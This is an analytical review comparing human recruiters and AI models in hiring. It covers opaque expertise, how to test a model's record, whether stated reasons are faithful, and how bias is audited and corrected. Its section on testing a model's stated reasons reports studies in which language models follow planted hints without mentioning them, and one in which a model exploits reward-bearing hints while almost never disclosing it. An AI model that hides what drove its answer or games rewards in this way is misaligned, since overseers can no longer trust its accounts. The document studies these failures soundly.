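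### Trusting an expert one cannot follow

Patients also rely on the doctor, whose reasoning they usually cannot follow either. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that this is often sensible. Someone without medical training who insisted on diagnosing herself would make more mistakes than someone who trusted a good doctor. Ross suggests that we could defer to some opaque AI systems in a similar way.

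Where the consequences are serious, she would consider an opaque system only if no transparent method could do the task equally well and the system's benefits outweighed the harm it might do. She expects many existing uses to fail these conditions. The screening model would fail if a scorecard would give the employer equally good results.

Ross also argues that it is reasonable to trust doctors, partly because examining boards certify them and can take away their licences. Large numbers of independently trained doctors tend to agree, and when they don't, a patient can usually go by the majority. Above all, these institutions have had a long time to show that they work. AI has what she calls a "short and checkered past", and the bodies that might certify it are new.

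Ross tentatively offers two substitutes. She wonders whether training a network for a great many epochs, or complete passes through the training data, could stand in for years of experience. This seems unlikely, because a doctor meets new patients every year, while the network goes over the same examples again. She also suggests building several models with different designs and different data to see whether they agree. Agreement would be better evidence, provided their data do not share the same fault. If five developers all train their models on decisions by recruiters who disliked career breaks, the models may all reject the applicant.

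The comparison also leaves out that other doctors can question an expert in technical terms. Her reasoning may be opaque to the patient but not to other doctors, whereas a network may be opaque even to the engineers who built it.

### What a tested record has to show

Producing a tested record requires inspecting a model's behaviour, even if nobody looks at its internals. Someone has to send the model applications and compare its scores with a better judgement of the same people. London also wants developers to test systems on data from varied settings, compare them with current practice in trials that measure real outcomes, and keep checking them after deployment. To confirm such a record, an examiner would need the logs to establish which version the developer tested, and the development records to learn what the developer trained the model to predict.

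Such tests are harder in hiring than in medicine. In a drug trial, researchers follow the patients who did not receive the drug as well as those who did. An employer that interviews only high scorers never finds out how the others would have done. Its records might show that nearly everyone it hired was good at the job, even if the model had turned away hundreds of people who would have been just as good.

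The employer could find out by inviting some low scorers at random. Suppose the model rejects 800 people, and recruiters interview 100 of them without knowing their scores and judge 20 to be suitable. The best estimate is that 20% of those rejected were suitable, or 160 people. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.08

so the true share probably lies between 12% and 28%, or roughly 100 to 220 people. This still relies on the recruiters' opinions. If the employer hired some of the low scorers and compared their work a year later, it would have better evidence, though at greater expense.

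An average can also hide a high error rate for one group. If a test includes only five applicants with foreign degrees, a model that gets 45% of such applicants wrong would still score all five correctly about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The employer needs to test enough cases of each kind it will meet in practice, and it has to know beforehand which kinds matter. Inspecting the training data could help, because an examiner who saw that it contained hardly any foreign degrees would know to test for them.

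The record also goes out of date. Unlike a lithium tablet, a model can change after its trial, so the employer must test it again whenever the developer retrains it or different people start to apply.

### A record cannot answer for itself

Even a thorough and recent test does not settle who will respond when something goes wrong. In *Coming to Terms with the Black Box Problem*, Felder (2021) takes up London's argument and asks whether statistical validation is enough to justify an opaque system in health care or is only one requirement. He argues that a validated system still needs someone to answer for it.

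This objection holds even if the tests are sound. Suppose the employer's sample shows that the model wrongly rejects fewer people than its recruiters did. When the applicant complains, the employer can tell her that one in five of the people the model rejected was suitable, but not whether she was one of them. Someone with the authority to invite her to an interview has to reread her application. Someone also has to decide that one in five is acceptable, defend that decision to people who lost interviews because of it, and withdraw the model if the next sample is worse.

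London could accept all this, since he wants his testing rules to make the users of AI more accountable. Zerilli and colleagues could too, because they would hold a human decision-maker to the same standard. If a recruiter with a good record rejected the applicant after two minutes' reading, the employer could not answer her complaint by listing the recruiter's past successes.

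## Whether people or models give truer accounts of their reasons

If the rejected applicant complains, someone can ask the recruiter why he turned her down, or ask the language model if one scored her. Zerilli and colleagues think such answers give people most of what they need, while Rudin objects that an explanation that only approximates a model may be wrong about the case in dispute. In effect they disagree about whether asking for reasons is a way of inspecting a decision-maker. An examiner can always learn something from an answer, because it is a piece of behaviour, but she can learn from it why the applicant lost her interview only if a different cause would have produced a different answer. For half a century psychologists have tested whether people's answers change with the cause, and computer scientists now test models by much the same method.

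### What people leave out

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

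Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment that is closer to hiring. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then reported how much each factor had influenced those judgements. The researchers worked out each factor's actual influence by comparing the judgements of readers who were given it with those of readers who were not.

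The reports matched the true influences almost perfectly for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). They were almost no use for the other judgements, with correlations of 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for liking. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect a reader. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports on all four judgements and were slightly more accurate than those reports on intelligence.

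Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgements by applying common beliefs about what usually influences such judgements. These beliefs are often right, so the reports often are too. But a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation. The same test is useful for models.

The two psychologists admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also expect people to report accurately when their profession spells out what should count, as with university admissions officers. A recruiter with written criteria might therefore explain his decisions correctly, though he could be reciting the criteria instead of remembering how he judged a particular file.

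Critics objected to some of the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the Bellows data found evidence that readers did have some access to their own reasoning. The original correlations are weak evidence, since each compares only five pairs of averages. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a philosophical objection, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the knit of the stockings and found the last pair finer, without knowing why it seemed finer. This may be an adequate defence of introspection, but the rejected applicant needs to know the causes too. If the recruiter found her file thin because he had just read an outstanding one, his account should include that.

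### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they mentioned afterwards were included.

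Some explanations fitted only the swapped-in face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, so part of the real reason sometimes survived. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

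People may notice the swap and be too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reopens the question with 64 participants, who chose between pictures on a screen while a camera measured their pupils. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the participant said anything. Participants also admitted later to noticing swaps they had not reported. The researchers call this conclusive evidence that people detect the change. That seems too strong, because pupils might react to something a person never consciously registers, and in one of the experiments only 11 people supplied data on swaps they had not reported. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that every participant who said nothing was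 deceived.

Which of the two interpretations is correct matters little to the applicant. Either people sincerely give reasons for a choice they did not make, or they knowingly make reasons up because an experimenter expects some. A recruiter whose manager asks for a reason is in a similar position to the people in the experiment.

### What people report well

Newer evidence is more favorable to human self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films. The options differed in nine ways, such as the size of a home, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was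 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 with films.

About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them lowered the averages for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and could earn money by working out the weights, were less accurate than the person who had made the choices, so people passed the observer test. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes than at reporting the weights. Those who had used a particular shortcut, such as attending only to the most important attribute, were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not.

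These findings are compatible with the stockings study, because Morris and colleagues asked people about a list of nine relevant attributes, whereas nobody gave the shoppers a list that included position. A recruiter can probably say how far he values experience over qualifications, but he is much less likely to know that he favours whichever file he reads last. People's reports also describe a pattern over 100 choices, while the applicant wants to know about a single decision.

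### Testing a model's stated reasons

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the output, whether or not they are good reasons. If a model rejected someone because of her postcode, an explanation that cites the postcode is faithful. An explanation that gave a more sensible reason instead would be unfaithful.

Many language models write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that precedes the answer. A model produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on everything before it, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the question, and something in the question can change the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

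Researchers test for this by planting a hint. Suppose an examiner asks a model which of four applicants to interview, and it picks C. She starts again with the same files and adds a line saying that the manager likes B. If the model now picks B, the line probably caused the change, and she reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the manager. Over many questions, the score is

faithfulness = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

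Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Suppose that in 100 trials the model switches to the hinted applicant 30 times and to one of the two other applicants 10 times, an average of five each. Chance should then account for about five of the 30 switches, and the hint for the other 25. If ten chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected score is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%.

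Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models a few worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and in another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The hints lowered accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the hint.

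Those models wrote out their steps because a user asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint was a note claiming that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

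In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both companies have since released newer models, so these percentages do not apply to what an employer would buy today. The test also covers only influences that someone thought to plant. A model's stated reasoning may always include a note from the manager but omit a career break that influenced the decision, and researchers have found hiring bias that never appears in the chain of thought.

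Even a low rate of disclosure can help an examiner who has many logs. If the same improper influence affects 20 decisions, and each chain of thought has an independent 25% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. If each has a 2% chance, the figure is about one in three. The applicant has only one decision to contest, so the chance that its chain of thought reveals the influence is just 25% or 2%.

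In both the hint test and the stocking survey, researchers introduce an influence and check whether the subject's explanation includes it. A model is a much better subject in one respect, because an examiner can ask it the same question with and without the hint, and it will not remember the first time. Nobody can do this with a recruiter, so psychologists usually have to infer influences from differences between groups.

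### How training and instructions change the reasons

A developer can change the reasons a model gives as well as its answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on rules about fairness or on inverted versions of those rules. Two people then classified a sample of the justifications without knowing which model had produced them. Before this training, about 40% of the justifications from Meta's LLaMA model appealed to safety rules and another 40% to moral principles. After training on the inverted rules, about 85% appealed to self-interest. The figure was about 65% for Pixtral, which also produced a good deal of nonsense. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its justifications were still moral ones.

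Instructions had just as strong an effect. When the researchers told the LLaMA models to value honesty and fairness, every justification in the sample appealed to moral principles, including those from the model trained on the inverted rules. The opposite instruction made about 85% of the original model's justifications self-interested, without extra training.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the rule a model stated with the action it chose in the same response. The two did not match in 1.4% of the original LLaMA model's responses, 17.7% after training on the inverted rules and 25.2% after training on the ordinary ones. So training on decent rules made the model's stated principles a worse guide to its actions. This evidence is weak, however, because the two language models that scored the responses agreed poorly about what counted as a match.

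The researchers accept that a justification may not describe how the model reached its choice. They argue that it can still serve as an account, because a forum judges the explanation an actor offers and cannot observe the actor's inner processes. That is reasonable when judging whether the stated principle is acceptable. But an employer that gives the applicant a respectable reason has not answered her complaint if something else caused the rejection. And if one line of instructions can replace self-interest with fairness in every justification, an examiner cannot learn much from the justifications without seeing the instructions.

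### Reasons as commitments

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), the philosopher Uwe Peters argues that someone who explains a decision both describes the past and commits to acting on the stated reason in future. Suppose the recruiter says he rejected the applicant because she lacked experience. If he invites someone with even less experience the next day, his colleagues will call him inconsistent. People learn from childhood to avoid that criticism by acting in line with what they have said. Even if the recruiter's explanation was wrong about the first applicant, it becomes a better guide to how he will treat the next ones.

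Peters finds support in the choice blindness experiments themselves. In follow-up studies, people who had explained why they chose a face they had actually rejected went on to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and many defended the opposite of their original view. The change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

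He contrasts this with software that explains another model's output. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explaining program attributes the prediction to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The program doesn't change the model, so the explanation will stay wrong unless a programmer intervenes. People may trust it too much because they are used to hearing reasons from people who then try to act on them.

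The evidence for Peters's argument is limited. The follow-up experiments show that people stick to a choice, not that they apply their reason for it to new cases. Someone who keeps preferring a face he once praised for its dark hair may not prefer dark hair in general. Peters also notes that others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, and infers that people mostly live up to the reasons they give. In recruitment, such accusations may be rare because nobody compares one rejection with another. He accepts that weakness of will and other failings get in the way, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems.

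A commitment also helps this applicant less than later ones. If the recruiter disliked her accent and told her she lacked experience, his effort to apply that reason consistently might protect the next person with the same accent. It does not get her an interview, and it could harm well-qualified but inexperienced people he would otherwise have invited. But if she learns that he invited someone less experienced, she can ask him to explain the difference.

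### Whether a model could be held to its reasons

Peters was writing about a program that explains a separate model. But when a language model states its own reasons, they become part of the text that shapes what it writes next. If it rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then reads a second application in the same conversation, the earlier reason may affect the second decision. A new conversation begins without that reason unless someone supplies it again.

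An employer could do that by keeping a list of the reasons its model has given and adding them to the instructions for every new application. The results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such instructions have strong effects, but also that the next instruction can undo them. Their experiment did not test whether a model that gave a reason in one dilemma followed it in later ones.

Developers could also train models to give more accurate reasons. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained language models to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated preferences, such as giving quiet twice as much weight as natural light. The models could then report these preferences with some accuracy, although nobody had described them to the models. Further training on explaining their choices made the reports more accurate, even for decisions outside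 that training. In the Anthropic experiments, rewarding a model for correct answers on hard problems also made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Some evidence suggests that a model can pass the observer test too. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, though only on simple tasks.

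This training brings a model's reports closer to its decisions, whereas in the process Peters describes, the report shapes later decisions. A developer might train for that by asking a model for its reason, giving it a new case to which the reason applies, and rewarding it for a consistent choice. But the model might learn to give reasons so vague that no choice could contradict them, as people under scrutiny sometimes do.

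It may be simpler to make the employer commit to an account of how its model decides. Peters suggests in passing that people working with a readable model could supply the self-correction that software lacks. An employer could announce that its model marks down career breaks only when they last more than two years, test the model every month on altered applications, and correct or withdraw it if the results don't match the announcement. Applicants could then hold the company to its announcement, regardless of any explanation the model generates.

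### The missing comparison

Researchers have compared people with observers on the same task, and Chen and colleagues compared two models on the same hints. None of these experiments compared people directly with models. Peters wrote in 2022 that he knew of no study that had tested whose explanations predict decisions better.

The 52 shoppers, none of whom mentioned position, are hard to compare with the model that mentioned a quarter of its hints, because a hint is a sentence the model has just read, while hardly anyone regards position on a table as a reason. The closest match is between the study of people by Morris and colleagues, which used homes and films, and the study of models in *Self-Interpretability*, which used flats and loans. Both compare reported weights with actual ones, but the people had held their preferences for years, while the models had just acquired theirs in training.

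A fair test would give recruiters and models the same job applications. The applications would vary at random in a few listed facts, such as experience, qualifications and career breaks, and in something that should not matter, such as a friendly note from a manager or the application's place in the pile. Recruiters and models would decide whom to interview and explain each decision. Researchers could then estimate what had influenced each decision-maker, check how often the explanations mentioned it, and see whether observers who knew only the decisions could identify those influences as well. Because recruiters remember applications, they would have to judge many similar ones instead of the same one twice.

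The test would need about 150 affected decisions each from recruiters and models to distinguish a 25% rate of mentioning the note from a 40% rate, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the note changes one decision in ten, recruiters and models would each have to make at least 1,500 decisions, and more would be needed if each recruiter's decisions resemble one another.

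To test Peters's claim, the researchers would ask only half the recruiters for reasons. A week later, all the recruiters would judge new applications, including some where a recruiter's stated reason and his earlier pattern of decisions would lead to different choices. If giving reasons commits people to following them, the recruiters who gave reasons should follow the stated reason more often than the others. The models would go through the same procedure under three conditions: with no record of their earlier reasons, with the record in their instructions, and after training to be consistent with it. If putting the record in the instructions worked as well for models as a week's memory does for recruiters, an employer could get much of what Peters values in human reasons by keeping a file of the model's reasons.

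## Whether bias is easier to find and correct in people or in models

An examiner who distrusts stated reasons can compare decisions instead. If a recruiter or a model treats women worse than equally qualified men, the difference should show up over enough cases. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that this comparison is much easier with a model. Discrimination by people is hard to prove in court because some lie about their motives and others do not know them. An examiner can look at a model's data and the goal its developer chose, and can run the model again on altered applications.

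Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often treat as one. The trainer learns from past cases and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. People decide what outcome the trainer should predict, which facts about applicants it may use, and which past cases it learns from. If a police department asks it to predict arrests, for example, the screener will favour different applicants than if the department asks it to predict who will get on well with residents. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener follows mechanically from these choices, so any gap between two groups must come from one of the choices or from differences that existed before anybody applied. An examiner can repeat the training with a different outcome and see whether the gap shrinks. If she suspects that the developer secretly marked women down, she can train her own model on the same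 data and check whether it predicts better.

She can do these things only if the developer has kept the data and the training procedure and is required to show them to her. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to keep both and show them to investigators, and they warn that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect.

Their argument also fits some models better than others. The developer in the hiring example trained its model on past hiring decisions, so an examiner can ask the developer why it chose to imitate earlier recruiters. An employer that tells a general-purpose language model to pick good candidates has not trained it to predict any particular outcome, and the model may have learned from far more text than anyone could examine. The examiner can still test how the model behaves, and most of the recent evidence comes from such tests.

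### Applicants who do not exist

Economists first developed these tests to detect bias in people. They send employers fictitious job applications, assign the names at random and count the replies. Because the names are random, a consistent difference in replies must come from the names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one, and the researchers varied age, work history and other details at random. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

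Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about one of them. They could identify individual companies because each had received hundreds of applications.

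The researchers could not identify the people responsible. Spreading the applications over many counties averaged out the habits of individual managers, which made a company-wide pattern visible. At the 23 companies, the researchers could establish only that discrimination occurred in at least 20% of the jobs, so many managers there may have treated both groups alike.

In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) worked out how much an auditor can learn about a single job. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and replies only to the white pair. An employer that ignored the names could have picked any of six pairs, so it would pick this one with a probability of 1/6. The two economists applied this to an earlier experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They estimated that at most 56% of the jobs that replied to two applicants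 were not discriminating, and 34% of the jobs that replied to two had picked the white pair. The probability that such a job was not discriminating is therefore at most

(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

An auditor who accused all these employers could be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

Kline and Walters estimate that an auditor using ten applications per job and a strict rule for making accusations would catch 7–10% of the jobs where employers discriminate and falsely accuse fewer than 0.2% of the others. Their preferred estimate is that employers discriminate in 17% of jobs. Out of 1,000 jobs, that is 170, of which the auditor would catch between 12 and 17, while falsely accusing one or two employers. This would help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but it would miss most of the discrimination. It also would not help an applicant prove anything about her own rejection. Kleinberg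 and colleagues note that in 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected a Black defendant's statistical evidence against his death sentence, because the evidence did not show discrimination in his own case.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a recruiter invites 30% of men and 28% of equally qualified women. An examiner who wants to detect this gap usually accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding one that exists. The number of applicants she needs in each group is then about

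(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.72) / (0.30 − 0.28)² ≈ 8,100

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two risks she has accepted, and the middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary by chance. Since she divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap would quadruple the number of applicants she needs.

An examiner with access to a model can send it 16,200 applications as soon as she has written them. A recruiter who reads 20 applications a day, 220 days a year, would need more than three and a half years to judge that many. By then his habits may have changed, and the men and women who applied will have differed in more than their sex.

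She also needs far fewer, because she can send the model the same application twice, as in the tests with planted hints, and change only the name. Most pairs will get the same decision, and she learns nothing from them about the size or direction of the gap. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, only the name can explain the difference in the remaining pairs. If the decisions differ in about 6% of pairs, she needs only about 1,100 pairs to detect a gap of two percentage points. Researchers who study recruiters cannot do this, so they must vary other details and accept the extra noise. Kleinberg and colleagues are therefore right about detection when the tester can run the model freely, though her result holds only for the version she tested.

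### The newest audits

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used name-only pairs in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They took about 6,000 real job advertisements, invented 24,024 pairs of applicants for them, and asked 14 language models for a one-word decision on each applicant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, decided differently within 1,396 of the pairs. If the names had made no difference, these pairs should have split about evenly. Instead, the model favoured the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443, which gives a gap of

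(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

This is about the same as the average gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers.

None of the 13 newer models showed a statistically significant preference for white names. Nine favoured Black names, by as much as 3.0 points, and most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias through the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. That is plausible, but the researchers included only one model from 2023 and did not test how training produced the change. They also point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment.

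Gao and colleagues gave every model the same instruction, so a recent model that looks nearly neutral in their results may be biased under a different one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under different names, together with various warnings against discrimination. When the prompt contained only a bare description of the task, the gaps in interview rates almost disappeared. When the researchers added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps reached 12%, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

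The details that would cause this were hard to predict. Three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6–9% when they had a description of the technology company Meta and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to be highly selective brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the description's phrases about diversity were responsible, but deleting those phrases left the gap about as large.

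The models' stated reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the applicant's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In the faithfulness tests, by contrast, models mentioned some of the planted hints they had used. With no mentions in 63 cases, the true rate of disclosure in this setting is probably below 5%. The researchers found the bias only because they could compare the decisions on each résumé under both names.

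*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) claims more generally that the choice of test can affect the result about as much as demographic bias does. An examiner should therefore test a model with the instructions the employer uses, which she will usually have to get from the employer.

The auditor also has to test everything the recruiter reads. Some employers may ask a model to summarise applications and leave the decision to a person. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which examined summaries of invented résumés, reports that the factual parts were stable when the applicant's name changed, while bias was concentrated in the parts that evaluated the applicant. An auditor who only checked whether the summaries stated people's qualifications correctly would miss that bias.

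### What a changed name leaves out

Suppose the examiner puts a man's name on the rejected applicant's file and the model gives it 41 again, which suggests that the name made no difference to her score. But the score rises to 63 when the examiner removes the career break, and women take such breaks more often than men. Both files in the name test contain the break, so the test can't show how much the break lowers women's scores as a group. The examiner has to compare the scores of the actual male and female applicants to find that out, and then check whether people with career breaks do the job any worse.

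A model can also infer an applicant's race without the name. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models they tested favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that the colleges differ in more than race, but a correction aimed specifically at race removed most of the gap. Deleting names before screening may therefore not hide applicants' race from a model.

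Tests on human recruiters have the same limits. Kline and colleagues add that their method cannot detect bias that appears only later in hiring, or only against applicants with other levels of qualification than the ones they invented.

### A score that measured cost instead of need

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in a commercial model that American hospitals were using to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developer wanted to identify the people with the greatest health needs, but it trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The model did not take race as an input, and changing patients' names would not have revealed the bias. Its cost predictions were also about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found little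 wrong.

The assumption about cost was the problem. Smart and Kasirzadeh explain in *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) that a group that has long been unable to afford adequate care will have low medical costs even when its members are ill. Their low spending can be a sign of unmet need.

Obermeyer's team had the scores, costs and medical records of patients at one large hospital. They compared Black and white patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores qualified them for automatic entry to the programme. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

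An examiner with access to the model's internals but no medical records could easily have missed this. As Smart and Kasirzadeh point out, an explanation of the model might correctly show that past costs strongly influenced the score without showing why one group's costs were low. The most useful part of the inspection was finding out what the developer had trained the model to predict. The team could then check that target against an independent measure of health, which an outsider would seldom have.

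Once the researchers had found the cause, it was fairly easy to correct. Working with the developer, they changed the target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. At the same score, Black patients still had more chronic illnesses than white patients, but the difference was 84% smaller. This figure describes the new scores, not the care patients later received.

The screening model, which imitates past recruiters, may have a similar fault. It would be harder to correct, because the employer never saw how well the people it rejected would have done the job, and even the records of those it hired can be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interviewed badly. If those women also do worse in the job, a model trained on the company's staff will underrate other women with similar qualifications on paper.

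### Correcting a model and correcting a person

Karvonen and Marks changed the inside of the model instead of its target. At every layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as a long row of numbers, v. The researchers fed models texts about people of different races and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, u, along which the model separates the groups. When a model read a new application, they measured how far its numbers lay along this direction and moved them to the midpoint between the groups, b:

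v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If Black applicants average 1 on this scale and white applicants average 3, the researchers set every applicant to 2 and leave the rest of the model's representation of them unchanged. They did the same for gender.

In four models whose internals are public, this usually reduced the gaps to below 1% and always to below 2.5%, in settings where written warnings had failed. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a model over the internet cannot use it without the developer's help. A gap of nearly 2.5% would also be larger than the average gap among the employers that Kline and colleagues studied.

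Nobody can make such a change to a recruiter. His employer can train him about bias, but Kleinberg and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tell whether the training had worked. The employer can also keep information from him, but this may have the opposite of the intended effect. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies suggesting that rules against asking about criminal records made American employers less willing to hire Black applicants, perhaps because employers used race to guess at what they could no longer ask.

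A company's procedures may be easier to change than its recruiters' attitudes. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies where replies to applicants tended to come from the same telephone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment. These companies may differ in other ways too, so the finding does not show that centralising recruitment would reduce discrimination elsewhere.

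Hiding information can make a model's decisions worse too. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, managers rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model that does not know who is a woman has to trust the low ratings, so it underrates women. If it does know, it can learn from past sales that the ratings given to women are worthless, and ignore them. Karvonen and Marks did the reverse when they stopped language models from using race and gender. Both corrections make sense because those models were reacting to signs of race and gender, whereas in the example the bias is already in the ratings. The wrong correction could leave the bias in place or increase it, so an employer needs to find the source first. American law may also forbid employers to use gender in this way, even to help women.

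The evidence on correction is more limited than the evidence on detection. Obermeyer's team and Karvonen and Marks both greatly reduced bias, but they knew which bias they were looking for and had access that few outsiders get. Neither result shows that the corrected models treated people fairly in use.

### The same mistake at many employers

Bias is easier to find and correct when many employers use one model, but the model's mistakes also spread further. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by a single employer is usually not a serious moral problem. It becomes serious when many employers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, because the same people may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

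Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their recruiters make mistakes independently, all ten will reject the same qualified applicant in about one case in ten million (0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001). If the employers share one model and one cut-off, all ten will reject the same qualified applicant in one case in five. The total number of wrong rejections is the same, but with the shared model they all fall on the same people.

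The difference would be smaller in practice. Recruiters often share the same prejudices, and employers can give a model different instructions and cut-offs. But Kline and colleagues found that discrimination does vary among companies that rely on people, so someone who meets prejudice at one may be treated better at another. A shared model could take away that chance. It may also shut out people who don't belong to any legally protected group. If a model marks down every application with an unusual layout, an auditor who compares men with women, or Black applicants with white ones, may not detect the problem.

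Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such decisions, so that the same people do not lose every time. An employer that invites a few low scorers at random to test its model would already be doing this to a small extent. Creel and Hellman explain why exclusion from many jobs at once would be wrong, but they do not measure how many applicants it affects. The class action against Workday, which supplies screening software to many large companies, may produce some evidence.

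A developer that corrects a fault in a shared model can also improve decisions at every employer that uses the model, while each of the 23 companies that Kline and colleagues identified would have to change the behaviour of managers across the country. But the results of Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model that seems fair under the developer's instructions may become biased under an employer's.

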